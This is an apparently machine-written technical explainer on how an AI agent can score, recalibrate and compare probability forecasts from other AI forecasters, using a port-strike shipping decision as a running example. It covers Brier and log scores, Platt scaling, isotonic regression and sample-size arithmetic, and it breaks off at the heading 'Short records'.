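# How AI agents should weight probabilistic forecasts produced by other AI systems

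## What an agent receives when another AI gives it a probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for an event that will either happen or not, such as 0.9 (or 90%) for a strike at a certain port before Friday. AI systems now produce forecasts on request about topics such as elections, car sales and stock listings, and other AI systems increasingly act on them. For example, an agent that plans deliveries may ask a forecasting system whether a port will stay open, and must then decide how much to trust the answer. Here, *forecaster* means the AI system that produces the probability, including its model, prompts and search tools, and *consuming agent* means the AI agent that receives forecasts from others and must decide what to believe or do.

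Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes the usual design as a frontier model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts and tools. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots, has published the prompt it uses for its own entries. The model gets the question, the exact criteria for a Yes and a summary of recent news. It must then write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. It ends with a percentage, the *stated probability*.

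Sometimes a probability comes with the reasoning behind it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints written explanations from three forecasting companies beside their probabilities. De Neufville argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision makers need such explanations, because they can do little with the probability of one outcome unless they also know why it is likely and what would change it. An agent that receives only the probability has to judge how far to trust it mostly from the forecaster's track record.

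### A shipment and a possible strike

Suppose an agent manages a shipment due to pass through a port where the union has set a strike deadline. A strike would cost 60,000 if the shipment isn't rerouted, and rerouting costs 30,000 whether or not there is a strike. If the probability of a strike is p, leaving the shipment alone has an expected cost of 60,000 × p, so rerouting has the lower expected cost when p is above 50%.

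*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that, at the threshold θ, θ/(1−θ) equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed event. A needless detour costs 30,000, and a missed strike costs 30,000 more than the detour would have, so the ratio is 1 and the threshold is one half.

Strikes followed 20% of similar deadlines in the past. On that base rate alone, the agent should leave the shipment where it is, which costs 12,000 on average. But the agent has also asked three forecasters, and A gives 0.90, B 0.62 and C 0.60. All three are above the threshold for rerouting, so an agent that accepts any of them without adjustment reroutes. A fairly small downward correction to B's or C's forecast would reverse the decision.

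Log odds are a better measure than percentage points of how far each forecaster has moved from the base rate, because going from 90% to 99% takes more evidence than going from 50% to 90%. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log odds.

| | Probability | Odds | Log odds | Shift from base rate |
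|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 | |
| Forecaster A | 0.90 | 9.00 | 2.20 | +3.58 |
| Forecaster B | 0.62 | 1.63 | 0.49 | +1.88 |
| Forecaster C | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.41 | +1.79 |

The scale is useful because new evidence multiplies the odds under Bayes' rule, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition. The multiplier is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. A's shift of 3.58 corresponds to a multiplier of 36. So if A started from the same 20%, its forecast implies that it found evidence 36 times as probable before a strike as before a settlement. B's forecast implies a multiplier of about 6.5, and C's implies a multiplier of 6.

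One can test whether a model's claimed factors are accurate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this for scientific hypotheses, measuring factors in decibans, which are ten times the factor's base-10 logarithm (A's 36 is about 15.6 decibans). When a model shifts its belief by some number of decibans, the actual odds that the hypothesis turns out to be supported should shift by the same number.

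Starting at −1.39 on this scale and adding all three shifts gives a 99.7% chance of a strike. This sum is right only if A, B and C each found separate evidence. If all three read the same news story about a union vote, the sum counts that story three times.

### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. If A gave a 0.90 probability that the port would close and it stays open, the forecast could still have been right, because events with a true chance of 90% fail to happen one time in ten. Evaluators therefore average the scores of many forecasts.

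The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. A strike would give A a score of 0.01, and a settlement would give it 0.81. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster put on what actually happened: 0.11 for A after a strike, 2.30 after a settlement. (Some platforms, Metaculus among them, drop the minus sign, so that higher is better.)

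Both scores are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. For the Brier score, if the true chance is p and the forecaster states x, the expected score is p(1−x)² + (1−p)x², which equals p(1−p) + (x−p)². The first term doesn't depend on x, and the second is zero only when x = p.

Many scoring rules that seem natural lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the true outcome. When forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. A developer who tuned a forecaster on that rule would get exaggerated probabilities, and an agent receiving one of them could not tell from the number alone that it was exaggerated.

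The Brier and log scores treat probabilities near 0% and 100% very differently. Metaculus calculates that moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. A single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens makes the forecaster's average log score infinite. In a solar-flare contest that Dimitriadis and colleagues re-examined, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log score.

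The Brier and log scores differ in how they weight decision thresholds. Every proper score is a weighted average of the losses that decision makers with different thresholds would suffer. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1. The log score therefore suits an agent that has to tell a one-in-a-thousand disaster from a one-in-a-hundred one. That sensitivity matters much less for the port, whose threshold is in the middle.

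Neither score means much without a baseline. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, but if strikes follow 20% of strike deadlines, saying 20% every time gives 0.16 with no knowledge of the individual disputes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six older models, without search tools, on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, always stating the overall rate of Yes outcomes scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a small but real improvement. The smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, which is better than always saying 50% but worse than always stating the overall rate.

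### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it states. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other.

Two hypothetical forecasters each give the probability of a strike for 100 past strike deadlines, 20 of which ended in strikes. The first always states the base rate of 20%. The second states 99% for 20 of the deadlines, 12 of which ended in strikes, and 1% for the other 80, 8 of which did. The second forecaster can tell riskier deadlines (60% ended in strikes) from safer ones (10%), but it is far too confident about both.

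| | Always 20% | Discriminating, overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.157 |
| Log score | 0.500 | 0.745 |
| Cost of acting on it, 100 shipments | 1,200,000 | 1,080,000 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of forecasts, weighted by group size. AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen strike got a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-strike, with ties counting as half.

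The forecasters have nearly the same Brier scores, although their forecasts are very different. The overconfident one has a much worse log score, worse even than always forecasting 50% (0.693). Yet an agent that rerouted based on its forecasts would have saved 120,000. At a threshold of 50%, the overconfidence does no harm, because 99% and the true 60% both justify rerouting. If rerouting cost 42,000, the threshold would be 70%, and the agent would reroute 20 times when it never should. It would then pay 1,320,000, more than if it had never asked for a forecast.

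*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) groups the Brier score with calibration measures, which is a little misleading, because the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. A decomposition that goes back to Murphy in 1973 separates the two. In the notation of Dimitriadis and colleagues, the mean score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. For the overconfident forecaster, that is 0.037 − 0.040 + 0.160. Sorting the deadlines improved its score by 0.040, but exaggerating the probabilities worsened it by 0.037. Bröcker showed in 2009 that every proper score, including the log score, can be decomposed in the same way, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts.

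Overconfidence is a less serious fault for the agent receiving the forecasts than giving every deadline the same probability, because the agent can correct for it. Reading every 99% as 60% and every 1% as 10% would lower the overconfident forecaster's Brier score to 0.12 without changing its ranking of the deadlines. Remapping can't improve the constant 20% forecast, because that forecast doesn't rank the deadlines at all.

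Real models show this gap too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of reading a language model's confidence. Their calibration errors were nearly the same (0.036 to 0.043), but a signal based on consensus in the model's behavior had more than twice the discrimination component of the model's stated confidence. The factor of two is rough, because the pooled figures for each signal come from somewhat different question sets. Still, an agent choosing among these signals by calibration error alone would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

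### How good AI forecasters are now

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as professional human ones. In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, the newest head-to-head comparison, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 1, 2026). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus's peer scores are differences in log score times 100. If the head-to-head points follow the same scale, the professionals put roughly 0.3% more probability, in relative terms, on what actually happened in summer 2026, down from 22% more in 2025. Individual professionals still had an edge, since four of the ten scored higher than every bot. On ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters"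 (people with outstanding forecasting records), the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding.

### Stated probability, track record and model uncertainty

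Those results concern the strongest systems on tournament questions, but the agent with the shipment is dealing with three particular forecasters and one port. For each forecaster, it needs to distinguish three things. The stated probability is the number as reported, before any correction. The track record is the forecaster's past probabilities and what actually happened. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the forecaster is reliable on this question.

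C's 0.60 expresses uncertainty about the strike. It doesn't measure model uncertainty, which is about how reliable C's strike forecasts are, since an untested forecaster could report the same 0.60.

Any of the three can be good while the other two are poor. Suppose a forecaster was released last week and has a dozen resolved questions, on which it did worse than the base rate would have. It has never handled a labor dispute. Asked about the port, it happens to find a notice that the union's members ratified a contract that morning, and it gives a probability of 2%. This number is excellent, but the forecaster's record is so poor and the doubt about this question so large that only the notice itself could give the agent a reason to believe it.

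A forecaster might instead have excellent scores on 2,000 questions about elections and share prices, but its developer has just replaced the underlying model. Its search tool can't open the page where the union posts announcements, a failing that de Neufville notes in current systems, so it misses the ratified contract and states 90%. The good scores come from a different model answering different questions.

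A forecaster's track record may not apply to a new model version or a different topic. On the same 34 geopolitics questions in the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102, while its successor, Opus 4.6, had a worse score of 0.229. Although the sample is small, an agent that relied on the old model's record would have greatly overestimated the new model's accuracy on these questions. An average can also hide differences between topics. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on forecasting platforms, in which probabilities generally matched event rates but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

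An AI system's record on plain yes-or-no events may be a poor guide to its answers on conditional questions, such as "Will the union strike if the port operator raises its offer?" Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

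An agent can also have low model uncertainty about a bad forecaster. Suppose a system has made 400 forecasts of whether a port strike would happen by a deadline, using the same model, prompts and search tools it uses today, and strikes followed only 30% of the times it gave a probability of 90%. This record leaves little doubt about how the system behaves on this sort of question. If it now gives 90% again, the agent can read that as something like 30% and leave the shipment where it is.

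## Correcting the probability a forecaster states

*Recalibrating* a forecast means adjusting its stated probability by a rule fitted to the forecaster's past results. For example, an agent might treat a stated 90% as 30%. Most forecasters need a smaller adjustment than this, and the direction varies between forecasters.

### Where the number comes from

A language model can write a probability as text, or a program can calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) take the second approach with a small model that revises another system's forecasts. They ask it a yes-or-no question and rescale its probabilities for "yes" and "no" so that the two add up to one. If the model assigns 0.30 to "yes" and 0.20 to "no", the forecast is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. They couldn't do this with GPT-5.1,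 so they asked that model to write a number.

The two methods can give different results for the same model. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for ranges that should contain the answer to an estimation question 90% of the time. The ranges it wrote contained the answer 63% of the time, compared with 85% for ranges built from its internal probabilities.

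The software around a model also affects the probability it reports. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent whose submitted probabilities are limited to between 2% and 98%, so a 98% from one of its runs may have been higher before the limit was applied. The software records 50% when a run fails, so if four runs give 95% and a fifth fails, the average is 86%, even though nothing the agent found supports the lower number. Forecasts also vary by chance from run to run. On one tournament question, five runs of this agent found different evidence, and their forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

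### Hedging, overconfidence and leaning toward "yes"

A forecaster *hedges* if its probabilities are too close to 50% and is *overconfident* if they are too far from it. It leans toward "yes" if its probabilities are too high on average, both above and below 50%. Researchers have found all three faults in language models.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, provides the main evidence for hedging. According to the report, a model that should forecast 85% may forecast 60%, probably because developers train models on human ratings of their answers. One example is a question about whether César Cielo's 50-metre freestyle record would last another month. OpenAI's o3 calculated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.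 The record survived, but the month included the Paris Olympics, so some allowance was reasonable and the example is weak evidence that models generally hedge.

Their test on 498 questions from ForecastBench is better evidence. They multiplied the log odds of each forecast by √3 (about 1.73), a factor Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. This moves 60% to 67% and 85% to 95%. The Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The gain from the multiplication alone may be smaller, because 0.1076 is also the report's score for the full system. That system includes a supervising agent, which lowered the score to 0.1125 without any multiplication.

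It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting excessive caution specific to language models. Each forecast was an average of ten runs, and averages tend to be too cautious even when the individual forecasts are not. The median forecasts of human superforecasters on the same questions scored best with a factor of 1.72, almost exactly √3.

The factor didn't improve a newer forecaster's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the AIA system, applied √3 to GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench questions released in mid-2026. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

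Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a lean toward "yes" in three older models. Each model forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions using only the title and background text. GPT-4o's average forecast was 11.8 percentage points higher than the share of questions that resolved Yes, Claude Sonnet's was 7.1 points higher, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 14.0 points higher. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, since about 27% of the questions got extreme and correct forecasts from all three. Spiro argues that this exposure would make a model look better calibrated, so the real lean could be larger.

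A simple preference for the word "yes" doesn't seem to explain Spiro's result. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral questions, with options A and B, to yes-or-no versions of the same questions in English. The yes-or-no wording increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong preferences for "yes" in some models and for "no" in others. Neither study is about forecasting. Another possible explanation is that people write forecasting questions about events that would be newsworthy, most of which don't happen, and the models didn't allow for that enough.

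Current models also differ in whether they overstate or understate probabilities. In *rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026), six models proposed small machine-learning experiments and gave the probability that each result would pass a threshold the model had set. On average, the probabilities from Muse Spark 1.3 and three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol) were too high, and those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. But each model was forecasting its own experiments, which passed 20% to 38% of the time for the four that overstated and about half the time for the two Claude models. If all six had stayed near 43%, the same four would have overstated and the same two would have understated. So the result doesn't show that a Claude model would also understate the chance of a strike.

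A single system can err in different directions on different topics. Murphy reports that his agent tends to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics.

An agent therefore has to fit a separate correction for each version of a forecaster and, if there are enough past results, for each type of question. It can't rely on a general rule such as "language models hedge".

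### Platt scaling

The usual correction is *Platt scaling*, which fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

corrected log odds = a × stated log odds + b

The slope a and the intercept b come from the forecaster's record:

1. Collect the probabilities that this version of the forecaster gave for events of this type, along with the outcomes.
2. Convert each probability to log odds. Because 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, replace them with values just inside the limits. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses one in a million and its complement.
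3. Find the a and b that give the corrected probabilities the best average log score. Any statistics package can do this as a logistic regression with one input.
4. For a new forecast, calculate the corrected log odds x and convert them back to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A slope below 1 pulls probabilities toward 50%, which corrects overconfidence, while a slope above 1 corrects hedging. A negative intercept lowers every probability, which corrects a lean toward "yes". For example, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, a stated 90% becomes 84.5% and a stated 50% becomes 38%.

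Suppose the records of the three strike forecasters give these slopes, all with intercepts of zero:

| | Stated probability | Log odds | Slope | Corrected log odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| Forecaster B | 0.62 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Forecaster C | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

A is overconfident. When it stated 90% in the past, the event happened about 80% of the time. B hedges by about as much as the AIA system did, and C is well calibrated. If the agent had assumed that all language models hedge and used √3 for all three, it would have raised A's forecast to 0.98, when it should have lowered it to 0.80.

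These corrections don't change what the agent would do on any one forecaster's advice, because a slope by itself never moves a probability across the 50% threshold, though an intercept can. If C had overestimated "yes" by the 7 to 14 points that Spiro found, its 0.60 should be corrected to between 0.46 and 0.53, and the agent might do better to leave the shipment alone.

Some systems use a slope without an intercept, a method called temperature scaling when applied to a model's internal probabilities. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows that this can fail badly. It tested 11 models on two question-answering tasks, asking each how confident it was in its answers. Some were almost certain of answers that were right about as often as guesses. A slope can lower their stated confidence to 50% but no further, even if only a quarter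 of the answers are right. For Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, the calibration error on one task was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 with a slope alone and 0.030 with a slope and an intercept.

Platt scaling doesn't improve discrimination, because with a positive slope it keeps all forecasts in the same order. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of four models with no special training in forecasting by factors of 5 to 11, while AUROC changed by at most 0.003. Platt scaling also can't separate cases for which the forecaster stated the same number. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model whose median confidence was 0.999 when it chose among 11 or more options. A method that used the model's probabilities for all the options spread most of those confidences between 0.41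 and 0.93, but an agent that receives only the 0.999 has to treat all such answers alike.

### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling assumes that a straight line on the log-odds scale describes the forecaster's errors. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher stated probability should never get a lower corrected one. It sorts past forecasts into groups by stated probability and compares how often the events in each group happened. If events happened less often in one group than in the group below it, the method merges the two groups.

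For example, suppose a forecaster said 60% for 20 events, of which 12 (60%) happened, and 70% for another 20, of which 10 (50%) happened. The events with the higher forecast happened less often, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and changes both forecasts to 55% (22 of 40).

This flexibility helps when the errors have an unusual shape and there is plenty of data. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* corrected probabilities from an outside source on 4,974 questions and found almost the same Brier score with isotonic regression (0.0756) as with Platt scaling (0.0757).

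With less data, the merging throws away information. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, the two methods had similar calibration errors, but isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5, and in the worst cases to one. An agent could then no longer tell a fairly safe answer from a very safe one. Isotonic regression can also change a stated 95% to 100% if the forecaster has said 95% only three times before and all three events happened. The log score is then infinite if the next event doesn't happen. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* notes that the method has no built-in protection against tiny samples.

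Platt scaling is therefore the better default for most agents. An agent rarely has thousands of resolved forecasts from one version of one forecaster, and Platt scaling needs far fewer because it fits a line with only two parameters.

### Overfitting and transfer

A correction can fit a forecaster's past results well and still make its next forecasts worse. This can happen because of *overfitting*, where the correction fits chance patterns in a small sample, or because the new questions differ from the old ones. Alur and colleagues measured how much the choice of past questions matters. They fitted each correction once on the benchmark they were testing, always leaving out the question to be corrected, and once on a different benchmark that other researchers had published in 2024.

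| Brier score | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

The uncorrected score was 0.1140, so both methods helped in both cases. But when fitted on the other benchmark, Platt scaling gave about half the improvement it gave when fitted on the same one, and isotonic regression gave only about a seventh. The fixed factor of √3, which needed no fitting, scored 0.1076, nearly as good as Platt scaling fitted on the same benchmark and clearly better than Platt scaling fitted on the other. A constant taken from elsewhere can therefore beat a correction fitted to a different set of questions, although the GPT-5.1 result shows that it can also make forecasts worse.

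Small samples make the slope uncertain. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives only probabilities of 20% and 80%, equally often, the standard error of its fitted slope is about 0.29 with 40 resolved questions. Chance could easily produce a slope anywhere from 0.44 to 1.56, so a slope of 0.63, like A's, would be weak evidence of overconfidence. With 400 questions, the standard error is about 0.09, and a slope of 0.63 would be hard to explain by chance.

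A sensible agent therefore starts with no correction and adds only as much as the data justify. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* does this by penalizing departures from a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

The same idea helps with question types. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* fits one line to all questions and another to each type, then averages the two, giving the type's line a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of past questions of that type. With 10 strike questions, the strike line gets a sixth of the weight, and with 450 it gets 90%. If the overall slope were 0.8 and the slope from 50 strike questions were 0.5, the agent would use 0.65. Murphy takes a simpler approach, using the same slope for all questions and adjusting the intercept separately for each source.

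Murphy also found that correction sometimes helps little. He measures accuracy with the Brier Index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In early tests with the model Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling added 1.5 points when the forecaster had no access to market prices and 0.7 when it did. The separate adjustments for each source raised these gains to 1.8 and 1.0. He found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Market prices are often already well calibrated, so forecasts that start from them need less correction.

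An agent should test any correction on questions it didn't use for fitting, and it should keep related forecasts on the same side of that split. Murphy notes that his own test may have given too favorable a result, because it left out only one forecast at a time and forecasts about the same question for other dates stayed in the fitting data. For the port, the agent should put all forecasts about one labor dispute in either the fitting data or the test data. It should also test the correction again whenever the forecaster's model, prompts or search tools change, or when the forecaster starts averaging several runs instead of using one.

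### "High confidence" and stated ranges

A forecaster may add a remark to its probability. C might give 0.60 "with high confidence", or 0.60 with a range of 50% to 70%. The remark alone isn't a reason to trust the forecast more, because it is just another output of the model and may be useless even if C's past probabilities are well calibrated. Its meaning can also be unclear, since "high confidence" could be about the strike itself or about the quality of C's research.

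Most of the evidence on ranges concerns quantities, such as prices, because one can check whether a range contained the true value. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 forecasting questions and let them search a news archive. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, did so 61.5% of the time. Across all the models, ranges given after one round of searching contained the true value about 86% of the time, compared with 65% after five rounds, probably because the models searched longer on harder questions, where an agent would most need a reliable range.

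The confidence level a model states for a range can tell you almost nothing about how often the range contains the answer. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 90%, 95% and 99% ranges, they contained the answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, but newer models are erratic too. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation tasks, 30 times each. Depending on the model and the task, between 23% and 100% of the 90% ranges contained the answer.

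The width of a range can still be informative. Brenne and Meske found that the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, with rank correlations of 0.57 for GPT-5, 0.51 for Claude and 0.28 for Gemini. Qin and Andriushchenko saw the same tendency in all 11 models they studied. An agent with a record of past ranges can therefore correct new ones, just as it corrects probabilities.

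The standard fix for forecasts that give a range for a quantity is *conformal prediction*. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% ranges for how many days strikes will last, and the agent has 99 past ranges with the true lengths. For each one, the agent measures how far the truth fell outside the range, counting the distance as negative if the truth was inside. It then sorts these distances and takes the 90th smallest. If that is 4 days, the agent widens every new range by 4 days at each end, so "5 to 12 days" becomes "1 to 16 days". The widened ranges will contain the truth at least 90% of the time if new questions are like the old ones. Epstein and colleagues used this method on 99% ranges and raised the share that contained the answer from about 65% to 99%.

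This doesn't work for C's range of 50% to 70%, because nobody observes the true probability of a strike. The agent can only test whether the range predicts how good the forecast is. It can split C's past forecasts by whether their range was narrow or wide, and fit a slope to each group. If the slope is near 1 for narrow ranges and 0.5 for wide ones, the agent should pull the forecasts with wide ranges toward 50%. If the slopes are about the same, the range adds nothing to the correction.

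The same test works for phrases such as "high confidence". If the forecaster uses many different phrases, the agent can first convert them to numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) averages how confident readers think each phrase sounds, then corrects that average with Platt scaling fitted to whether past answers were right. Platt scaling did better in the paper's tests than isotonic regression and the other methods.

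Some systems already act on such labels. The supervising agent in the AIA system rates its confidence in each revised forecast as high, medium or low, and the system keeps only the revisions rated high. The score improved with this setup, but the supervisor also did extra research, so the improvement doesn't establish that the labels were accurate.

If C's past "high confidence" forecasts were no more accurate and no better calibrated than its others, the agent should ignore the remark and keep C at 0.60.

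## Judging a forecaster by its track record

After correction, the agent has forecasts of 0.80 from A, 0.70 from B and 0.60 from C. The corrections don't show which of the three predicts strikes best, so the agent has to compare their past accuracy. Plain averages of their Brier scores aren't a fair comparison, because a Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

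A fair comparison of B and C goes like this:

1. Keep only the questions that both forecasters answered on the same date. A forecast from the day before a strike deadline can draw on news that a forecast from the month before could not.
2. Correct both sets of probabilities as the agent would in use, with corrections fitted to other questions.
3. For each question, subtract C's Brier score from B's.
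4. Average the n differences and calculate their standard deviation, s.
5. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap is the average ± 1.96 × s/√n.

If B forecasts a 0.70 probability of a strike, C forecasts 0.60, and the strike happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, a difference of −0.07. If the two sides settle instead, the difference is +0.13. Suppose the differences over 100 past deadlines average −0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the average then runs from about −0.032 to +0.008. B has done better so far, but C could still be the better forecaster.

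Subtracting C's score from B's on each question removes much of the luck they share, since a surprise settlement hurts both. If each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.875, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. If B and C answered separate sets of questions, the agent would need eight times as many questions per forecaster to compare them with the same precision.

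In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals and a group of bots forecast the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half of that time without seeing the professionals' forecasts. The professionals led by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points in their favor to 2.37 points in the bots' favor.

### How many questions it takes

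To detect a true gap of δ with 80% power (that is, to find it in four out of five such tests, at the usual 5% significance level), the agent needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ² = 7.84 × s²/δ²

independent questions. With s = 0.10, this gives:

| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 |
| 0.02 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 784 |
| 0.005 | 3,136 |

The number of questions needed depends as much on the standard deviation of the score differences as on the gap to be detected. For two forecasters that nearly always agree, the standard deviation might be 0.05, so 196 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 0.01. The Metaculus interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points, so detecting a true lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 tournaments of that size.

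Few agents will ever have 784 resolved strike questions from the same two forecasters, and by the time one did, both forecasters would probably be obsolete. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) estimated that the best models' Brier scores were improving by 0.016 a year, so a gap of 0.01 equals seven or eight months of progress.

A gap that small may not be worth detecting anyway. The Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally, so a difference in scores can be converted into money by averaging the savings over every rerouting price from 0 to 60,000. A Brier score lower by 0.01 saves an average of 300 per shipment. The agent should look only for large gaps and treat forecasters with similar scores as roughly equal.

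### Related questions count for fewer

These sample sizes assume independent questions. If a forecaster misjudges a labor dispute on Monday, it will probably misjudge it on Thursday too, and the second mistake adds little information. When questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. For example, 784 forecasts might cover 98 disputes at eight dates each. With r = 0.5, they are worth about 174.

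Published tests have this structure too. Alur and colleagues tested the AIA system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, made up of 322 markets at five dates each. With the same r of 0.5, they would be worth about 537 independent questions. ForecastBench requires eight forecasts on each question it generates from a data series, with deadlines from a week to ten years away. Its original version also paired questions, and one pair could require 32 forecasts (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*).

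The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each dispute and treat each dispute as one observation. This still overstates the evidence if several disputes involve the same union or the same recession. Metaculus gives less weight to some bot questions whose outcomes may be related.

### When the question sets differ

Two forecasters have often answered few or no questions in common, so an agent comparing them has to estimate how hard each set was. Bastani and colleagues explain that ForecastBench does this in two ways. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, it treats the market price as a probability and subtracts the price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Questions from data series have no price, so it fits a model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise. If two forecasters share no questions, the model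 can compare them only when other forecasters link them in a chain, each sharing questions with the next.

Suppose B scored 0.12 on questions where the market scored 0.10, and C scored 0.09 on questions where the market scored 0.06. C has the better (lower) raw score, but B did better relative to the market, because it was worse than the market by 0.02 and C was worse by 0.03.

Subtracting the market's whole score can overcorrect, though. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, Dominus (2026) found that when the market's Brier score on a question is 0.10 higher, the average entrant's is only about 0.067 higher. Full subtraction therefore favors forecasters who had harder questions. If the agent subtracts 67% of the market's score instead, C is slightly ahead again, at 0.050 against 0.053.

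Adjusting scores is still much better than not adjusting them. Dominus cites simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. In these simulations, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true accuracy, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. But a small lead that depends on the adjustment is weak evidence of greater accuracy.

### Short records

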